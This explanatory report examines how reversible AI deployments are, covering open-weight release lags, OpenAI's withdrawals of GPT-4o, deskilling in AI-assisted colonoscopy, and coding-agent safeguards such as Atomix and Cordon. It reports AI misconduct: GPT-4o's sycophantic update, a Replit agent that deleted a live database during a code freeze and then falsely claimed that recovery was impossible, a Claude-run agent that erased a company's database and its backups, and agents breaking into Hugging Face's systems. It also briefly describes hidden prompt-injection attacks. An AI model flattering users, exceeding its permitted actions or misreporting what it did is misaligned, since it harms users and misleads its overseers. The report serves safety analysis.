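Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity alone.

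In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, published in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure.

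These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag was shrinking, but the two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had no open equivalent at the time. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, which then led the open models on offensive cyber tasks, was still far behind the leading American models.

### How long holding back can help

If open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, a developer that keeps a frontier model's weights private in January can expect an open equivalent between May and August. After that, keeping the weights private protects people from very little. But the delay can have lasting value if defenders use a hosted version in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses.

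Suppose publishing the weights would bring benefits of 10 a month, and harm of 15 a month until defenders have made their repairs, which takes them six months. The value of holding back, compared with publishing at once, is

the lag or the repair time, whichever is shorter × (monthly harm − monthly benefit).

With a lag of four months, the net benefit of holding back is 20 (4 × 5), and defenders then face two months of attacks before they are ready. With a lag of seven months, it is 30 (6 × 5), because repairs are complete after six months and the developer can then publish. If customers already get 8 of the monthly 10 from a hosted version, holding back gives up only 2 a month, and the net benefits rise to 52 and 78. If the benefits of publishing exceed the harm, holding back is a loss however long the lag.

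The relevant lag for gpt-oss was close to zero, since it was not at the frontier and comparable open models existed. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, DeepSeek R1-0528 142 and Qwen3 Thinking 146, though the margins of error overlap. Keeping gpt-oss private for another six months would probably have prevented little harm. This argument supports OpenAI's decision better than the worst-case test alone, but it wouldn't apply to a company publishing the most capable model.

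The lag also depends on when developers choose to release their models. If every leading open developer waited three months longer, a lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten. A developer that waits alone may just lose its place to a competitor, as in the races described earlier. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but so far not open ones, so the reviews don't solve this problem.

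On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners evaluated the model before Z.ai released the weights. The delay adds about 7 to 12% to a lag of four to seven months. Two weeks may be enough time to find a fault in the model, but not for hospitals to replace vulnerable software.

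In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser developers can respond by delivering fixes faster, but Z.ai can no longer switch the model off.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes more deliberate staging. The company, which publishes open models itself, would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports at each point, while helping defenders prepare. The developer can stop at any stage except the last, publication of the weights, so it has to learn what it needs to before then. For a frontier model with dangerous cyber skills, the 2026 estimates suggest that it has months rather than years to do so.

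## GPT-4o and AI-assisted colonoscopy: withdrawal after people depend on a system

OpenAI cannot take back gpt-oss, but it can change the model behind ChatGPT in about a day. It withdrew GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, in whole or in part three times. Users hardly objected the first time. The second time, they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the model within days. They protested again the third time, but OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

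### The flattering update

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI rolled out an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI regarded as a possible risk to mental health.

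OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked useful separately, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

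Before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. It launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

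The small trial was a staged release, and it failed because OpenAI measured how much people liked the update, and people like flattery even though it harms them. A larger trial would have produced more misleading approval, so a staged release works only if someone looks for the harm. OpenAI had already written down that its models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was concerned that it had nevertheless deployed a model with such clearly different goals (Fortune, 2025).

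By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This change reduced much of the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable, and the update was gone about five days after the first users received it.

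Five days is quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them had acted on bad advice before the rollback.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The main drawback is that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a good update because of a mistaken hunch. That seems minor for a personality change, since users lose little by getting it two weeks later.

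### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Users had no transition period (Willison, 2025). Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it and old conversations opened in the new model. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Altman held a question session on Reddit, which quickly filled with complaints.

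On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying ChatGPT users. VentureBeat reported that he also pledged to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways.

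On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would try again to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI had since made its newer models more personable and let users adjust their tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

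The group may have been larger than that percentage suggests. If the percentage is of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, the group was 500,000 people, but OpenAI did not publish the number. Only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so its share among them must have been higher. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold.

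According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and universities could use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that they had set up for particular tasks. This gave them 64 days' notice, compared with 15 for individual subscribers. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

| What OpenAI withdrew | How long people had used it | Notice to individual users | Outcome |
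|---|---|---|---|
| The April 2025 update | Up to five days | None | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | None | OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | OpenAI retired it despite protests |

### Technical and social reversibility

OpenAI was technically able to make all three withdrawals because it controlled the model and had kept the earlier versions. Such control makes a deployment *technically reversible*, but the deployment is *socially reversible* only if users are not locked in. The April update was both, since hardly anyone could have grown used to it in five days. By August, GPT-4o was still technically reversible, but many users no longer found its loss acceptable.

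This fits O'Brien and colleagues' expectation that companies become less willing to pull a model as more people adopt it. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and more time could solve that problem. Others were attached to the model's manner, and *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that Altman called the abrupt removal a mistake because many users had formed strong attachments to specific versions. A longer notice period helps these users prepare, but it doesn't give them an equivalent model.

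Attachment to a model is especially awkward if the quality people like also harms them. OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as one of the dangers of the flattering update, and a model that encourages such reliance also creates users who will resist its withdrawal. But it would be unfair to assume that everyone who protested in August was emotionally over-reliant. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering update, and wanting to keep a familiar tool for work is a good reason to object.

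The two-period example (+10 a period if the system is safe, −30 if it is harmful, with a probability of safety of 0.8) can include such dependence. Suppose that withdrawing a harmful system costs its users w, because they have come to rely on it. Reversible deployment is then worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × (30 + w) = 10 − 0.2w.

If w is 10, this equals 8, which is no better than waiting. If w is 30, stopping the system does as much damage as running it for another period, so the ability to stop is worth nothing even though the off switch works.

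A company will reach that point at a different time from its users. If it bears half of the harm, stopping a harmful system saves it 15, so it will keep the system running if cancelled subscriptions would cost it more than that. Competition makes this more likely, because unhappy subscribers can switch to a competitor. OpenAI's reversal in August shows how quickly such pressure can work, although nothing suggests that bringing GPT-4o back was dangerous.

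### Polish doctors who worked with AI

A person who misses GPT-4o can still write an email without it. Dependence is more serious when people lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the video.

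In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial in which the examination date decided whether the AI was on, so doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its introduction to give doctors time to get used to it.

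The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
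| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

The Polish figures give little support to the argument that a decline in unassisted detection doesn't matter as long as the AI stays on and finds more. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre sets out this argument without endorsing it. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on the days with AI, which was more than on the days without it but no more than the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. The drop from 28.4% is small enough to be chance, so the AI may not have made detection worse overall, but it didn't visibly improve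 it either.

This also complicates the evidence in favour of AI. Trials usually compare examinations with and without AI in the same period. If using AI makes doctors less attentive when they work without it, part of the apparent benefit comes from a decline in the comparison group.

### Other explanations for the decline

The study was observational, and the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

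The patients also differed after the AI arrived. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The statistical adjustment covers age and sex but not unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations for the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused it.

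The fall was also uneven. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had been finding the most adenomas, which could mean that their doctors had more skill to lose or that an unusually good period had ended. Among the five female doctors, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the decline among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number per examination hardly changed. These details make the study a reasonable warning about attention in the presence of AI, but weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

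### What happened after clinics removed the AI

For reversibility, the more important question is how doctors perform once the AI has gone for good. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the full withdrawal. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they were using it, and after the researchers had taken it away. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

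The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is quicker than counting adenomas, which requires laboratory analysis, but less well validated.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same, which looks more like chance than a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

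That is encouraging, but the two studies examined different situations, so the Norwegian study isn't a replication of the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, and that whole group had been gaining practice during the study, which could hide a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for them, but a smaller one is possible.

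Other studies don't settle whether using AI weakens doctors' unassisted detection. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, unassisted detection held up after AI was introduced, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. All of this evidence concerns people who learned at least the basics of the job without AI. Doctors who had never worked without it would have no earlier skill to return to if it were withdrawn.

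### A model of losing and relearning a skill

If some skill does disappear, it may affect more than the individual. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people decide whether to use AI by watching one another. Each person has a skill between 0 and 1. Someone who works without AI improves through practice, and someone who relies on AI gets worse:

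without AI, skill rises at the rate λ × (1 − skill)

with AI, skill falls at the rate λ × skill.

In the model, a person without AI earns an amount equal to their skill, so an expert earns 1. Everyone who uses AI earns the same amount b, whatever their skill. Each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy them, with a higher probability if the colleague earns more. People don't think ahead, so an AI user who copies an expert expects to do as well as the expert, but then has to work with the skill they have left.

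The result depends on how fast skills change compared with how often people switch between the two ways of working. Lambiotte writes this ratio as ρ and mostly uses 0.4. For example, people might reconsider their use of AI about once a week, while their skills take about five weeks to adjust. A person who starts with no skill and practises would then reach 18% of full skill after one week, 33% after two and 63% after five.

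If everyone is an expert and one person tries AI, that person earns b while the others earn 1, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1. If instead everyone has relied on AI for so long that their skill is gone, a "holdout" who stops using it earns almost nothing at first. The holdout improves with practice, but may give up before benefiting from it. Working without AI spreads only if a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b. At a ratio of 0.4, and with Lambiotte's setting for how strongly earnings influence copying, this happens only if b is below about 0.32. At that threshold, a holdout lasts two weeks on average.

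Both states can therefore persist when b is between 0.32 and 1. If b is 0.6, for example, experts earn 1 each and have no reason to adopt AI, while a population that already relies on AI keeps doing so even though its members earn only 0.6 each. Without any loss of skill, both thresholds would be 1, and a population could not get stuck with the lower earnings.

The threshold for return depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, it rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so return becomes possible while AI is still worth more. How fast people forget doesn't change either threshold, but it affects how easily a mixed population tips into dependence. With b at 0.6, the tipping point is about 71% of people using AI if skills fade at half the usual speed and 48% if they fade at twice that speed, provided skills have had time to adjust.

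A short period of cheap AI can also have lasting effects. Lambiotte raises b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a temporary price cut might, and then lowers it again. Here he assumes that people sometimes choose at random instead of copying, so there is always someone to imitate. The population returned to working without AI in every simulation after 15 weeks at the higher value, but never did within the simulated time after 17 weeks. A supplier could in principle make customers dependent with about four months of low prices.

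Lambiotte did not fit this theoretical model to data, and the weeks are only illustrative, so 0.32 is not an estimate for doctors or anyone else. The model lets skill fall to zero, whereas the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, which may not reflect a loss of skill. The model also assumes that AI is equally useful to experts and novices, and that individuals choose for themselves.

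That last assumption matters a lot, because an employer can plan ahead. Suppose the employer of the population stuck at 0.6 bans AI until everyone has relearned the job. Workers earn less than before for about four and a half weeks, and the total shortfall is a little over one week of an expert's output. After about 11 weeks the employer has made up the loss, and from then on each worker earns more than 0.6. In the model, people stay dependent because they give up too soon and copy others who have done the same. A real employer might still refuse to ban AI if a competitor would take its customers during those weeks, or if nobody remained to teach the old method.

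### Which precautions keep return possible

Users can return to an old version if the company keeps it, but OpenAI said that retiring models lets it focus on those most people use. Limiting who can use an old version, and for how long, is cheaper than keeping it available to everyone indefinitely. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large organisations some older models for a limited transition period. This helps people whose work depends on a particular version, but not a clinic whose doctors can no longer work without AI.

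When a company retires a model for ordinary business reasons, a notice period gives customers time to test a replacement and adjust to it, and the company pays to run the old model for longer. If the model is harmful, the harm continues during the notice period. In the two-period example, a notice period that lasts a fifth of a period adds 6 to the harm from the model, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm from withdrawal by more than 6. OpenAI was right to give no notice when it withdrew the flattering update. A company also cannot give notice when a government orders it to suspend a model at once, so customers who could not cope with a sudden loss need a fallback in advance.

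Regular practice without the system addresses the loss of skill directly, but doctors may miss more growths during that practice. *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20%. If doctors find adenomas in 25 of every 100 patients without AI and in 30 with it, switching it off one day in five means they miss adenomas in about one more patient per 100. The difference may be smaller for skilled doctors. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial at clinics that already found many adenomas, AI did not significantly raise the detection rate, and most of the additional adenomas doctors found with it were tiny.

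Junior doctors gained more from AI in that trial, so their patients lose more on days without it. But junior doctors also have the most to learn, and it isn't certain that AI hinders their learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study compared only six doctors.

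Practice days alone may not be enough, since the doctors in the Polish study worked without AI about half the time and still found fewer adenomas. If the cause was a lapse of attention, more such days might not help. A clinic should therefore also track how well its doctors do when the AI is off. This takes little extra work where clinics already record detection rates, and it would show whether the doctors could manage if the system had to be withdrawn.

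Lambiotte's model gives a reason to keep some people who don't use AI at all. In one of his examples, a given amount of skill contributes about three times as much to a return when it belongs to someone who works without AI as when it belongs to an AI user, whose skill keeps fading. A hospital could have a few doctors work unassisted and train the others if necessary. It would have to accept somewhat lower detection by those doctors if AI does help, and it should tell their patients.

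A supplier has little reason to pay for the practice and training doctors need to work without its system, because a customer who cannot leave is worth more to it. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using the system will probably have to budget for them itself, and starting will cost least before the doctors who learned without AI retire.

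## Coding agents: actions that cannot be undone

Switching off an AI agent stops its next action but does not undo the earlier ones. This matters especially for coding agents, which write and run software and often have access to a business's live systems. In 2025 and again in 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database before anyone could intervene. The companies then depended on someone being able to undo the deletion.

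### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

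When Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway, and on 18 July he posted that the rollback had worked (LatestLY reproduces the post). The false reply could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text and may be as wrong as its reply about the rollback. Users therefore need a way to see which backups exist without asking the agent.

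Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a change without risking their code. Masad also responded to complaints about the freeze, which had evidently been an instruction to the agent rather than a lock.

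These changes make the product less convenient. With separate databases, a user has to try a change on the test copy and then move it to the live site, and in planning-only mode the agent doesn't build anything. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverses the user's own edits and affects the whole development environment. Someone who goes back to the morning's version to recover a lost table may lose the afternoon's work. These drawbacks are minor for a business with real customers, though someone building a recipe site for friends might prefer the faster version.

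The second incident took longer to repair. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds. The same command erased the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

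Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. A few days later it did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and it applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. But the recovery couldn't undo the effects of the 30-hour outage on PocketOS's customers. A rental firm that can't look up its bookings for a day may have to turn drivers away.

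*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Lemkin could restore his data himself, but PocketOS failed the second condition because it had to wait for Railway, even though a copy of the data survived. A company that relies on backups should therefore check whether the agent can delete them and whether its own staff can restore them.

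### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common irreversible actions are, which two incidents can't show. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who use Claude through its programming interface. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. The researchers could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons, so they had Claude read each call and the conversation around it and judge how risky the call was, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a human was involved. They also studied sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they could follow from start to finish.

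Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

At a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. If humans were involved in these as often as in the rest, about 2,160 (27%) would have no human in the loop. The real number could be lower, because people may watch irreversible actions more closely. It could also be higher, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified a human in the loop where there was none. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

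The 8,000 figure is uncertain, because a classifier for rare events can be right almost every time and still give a misleading total. Suppose Claude recognises every irreversible action but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the reversible ones. Nearly 5,000 of the 8,000 would then be false alarms, and the true figure would be about 3,000. If Claude instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the irreversible actions, the true figure would be 16,000.

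Some mistakes are also hard to avoid when a model judges one call at a time. Claude could not tell whether a customer's backups would survive a deletion, and in the PocketOS case even the provider was unsure for several days. Claude also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, which would make agents look more dangerous than they are.

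The 0.8% figure is also a share of calls rather than tasks. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and an agent may edit the same file dozens of times in one job. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 50 calls per task would take at least one in about a third of its tasks (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in work such as customer service, so the rate for a company that uses agents to answer customers is likely to be far higher than 0.8%.

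Whether an action can be undone also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Most emails to customers are harmless even though they can't be unsent, while the deletion at PocketOS did a lot of harm even though Railway eventually reversed it. Anthropic's figure is reassuring about how often agents take irreversible actions, but it is little help in judging how harmful the worst of those actions are.

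### How undo works for agents

Engineers have several ways to make an agent's actions reversible, most of which they borrowed from databases.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The system saves the current state before the agent acts, and can restore it | Restoring it may erase later work |
| Trial run | The agent works on a test copy or in a simulation first | The live system may behave differently |
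| Transaction | Changes stay provisional until they pass a check | It covers only the tools connected to it |
| Compensating action | A second action counteracts the first, such as cancelling a booking | It may cost money, and others may have acted on the booking |
| Delayed sending | The system holds a message or payment until the task has succeeded | The recipient waits |

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a system restores a snapshot to undo an agent's edit after someone else has edited the same file. Restoring the snapshot removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work every time. Comparing and merging the versions instead kept the later work if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a human to resolve.

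Compensating actions need more planning. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person asked for approval can see how they would recover. This seems useful, since a person can better judge a request to delete a database if they know it can't be restored.

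Few systems offer any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Atomix, a system that holds back the final step

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. Its example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the traveller no longer wants the hotel, and the email would be false.

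Atomix sits between the agent and its tools and handles each action according to its type. It carries out *reversible* actions, such as reserving the hotel, immediately and stores a way to cancel them. It postpones *bufferable* actions, such as writing a local file, until the end. It also holds back *irreversible* actions, such as sending the email, and gives the agent only a notice that the message is queued.

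When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of actions. It waits until no earlier task can still change the same bookings, then checks that nothing the agent relied on has changed. If the check passes, it sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If not, it discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well Atomix copes with technical faults by making 30% of an agent's tool calls fail at random during online-shop support tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes behind. With six of the seven alternatives, it completed between 0 and 7%. The seventh, which restores an earlier checkpoint and tries again, reached 53%, effectively a tie with Atomix given only 30 tasks per method.

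In a test of 500 tasks that had to be abandoned, clearly fewer emails went out with Atomix than with the checkpoint method.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as the wrong type | 300 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails it should have sent. Two older techniques blocked every wrong email too, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

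Atomix adds only microseconds to a tool call. In the main test of agents competing for the same order, it caused no measurable waiting, while locking the whole job caused an average wait of 112 milliseconds. Users are more likely to notice that messages aren't sent until the whole job is done. An agent that spends an hour on a repair can't tell the customer after five minutes that help is on the way unless the developer treats that message as a separate task.

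The main danger is that a developer may label an action incorrectly. Atomix relies on these labels, and one wrong label let 60% of the bad emails through (last row of the table). Atomix also works only on actions that pass through it. If a job contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no system of this kind can prevent that.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is sensible, although developers can add their own check before the final step. Without one, Atomix would have delayed the PocketOS deletion until the agent finished its task, then carried it out.

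*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a similar system. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files, and Cordon checks all the changes together before applying them to the real ones. In one case, Cordon blocked a routine-looking cleanup command because the number of files it would have deleted exceeded a limit. Cordon stopped all 45 risky jobs in the test, while existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed those jobs themselves, however, so other risky jobs may get past it.

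Cordon undid failed work in about 4 milliseconds. Restoring files with Git, the version-control program most developers use, typically left 73 differences behind, because Git doesn't track everything an agent creates. When a person approved each flagged action, jobs took 22.7% longer on average, or about 6 seconds, which is a small delay for a job that could delete a customer database.

### What no undo reaches

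All of these systems work on records that their owner controls, so restoring a database doesn't delete private data that an agent has already sent to an outsider. The company can sometimes limit the harm, for example by changing a leaked password, but it has no such fix for a leaked medical record.

A correction to a sent message can also come too late. If an agent mistakenly emails a tenant to say her lease has ended, she may sign another lease before the correction arrives. A mistaken payment is much harder to recover from a fraudster who has emptied the account than from a recipient who cooperates.

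The losses that are hardest to undo fall on people and companies that never chose to use the agent, such as PocketOS's customers and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026. A company may therefore owe compensation even if it can fully restore its own systems, and a reversibility requirement that covers only the company's own data would not account for these losses.

### Asking a human only before irreversible actions

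If an action can't be undone, the remaining safeguard is to stop the agent before it acts. The simplest rule is that a human must approve every action. At 10 seconds each, approving a million actions would take about 2,800 hours, while approving only the 0.8% that Anthropic counted as irreversible would take about 22 hours.

The saving is smaller in other kinds of work. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often their own system would have requested approval in 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary tasks such as customer service. The system lets an agent act freely only if the action has no effect or the user can fully restore the earlier state. It would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. That is far fewer than requiring approval for every call, but nine more than a crude rule of asking before every change.

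The system did help against attacks. In other recordings, someone had hidden hostile instructions in the material that the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks each to a particular action. The crude rule would have asked for approval before 18 of those actions, and their system before all 29. The difference came from web requests, which look like reading but can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The result depends on treating such requests as possible leaks, and it doesn't show that the person asked for approval would have refused.

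People who must approve every action tend to stop checking what they approve. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that new users turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

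Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but the argument is sound for actions that a user can reverse. Someone who notices a bad edit a minute later can stop the agent and restore the file. Monitoring is much less effective when the action is final. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds, and anyone watching would have had to understand the command and react within that time. Experienced users' habits are therefore a good reason to stop requiring approval for reversible actions, but not for irreversible ones.

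Having a reviewer approve fewer actions can be safer as well as faster, even with a mediocre classifier, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a reviewer who has to approve a million actions gets tired and catches only 20% of the serious mistakes among the irreversible ones, while a reviewer who sees only the actions flagged as irreversible catches 80% of the serious mistakes that reach her. If the classifier misses 10% of the irreversible actions, the second reviewer still catches 72% of the mistakes overall (0.9 × 80%). She does worse than the first only if the classifier misses more than 75% of the irreversible actions.

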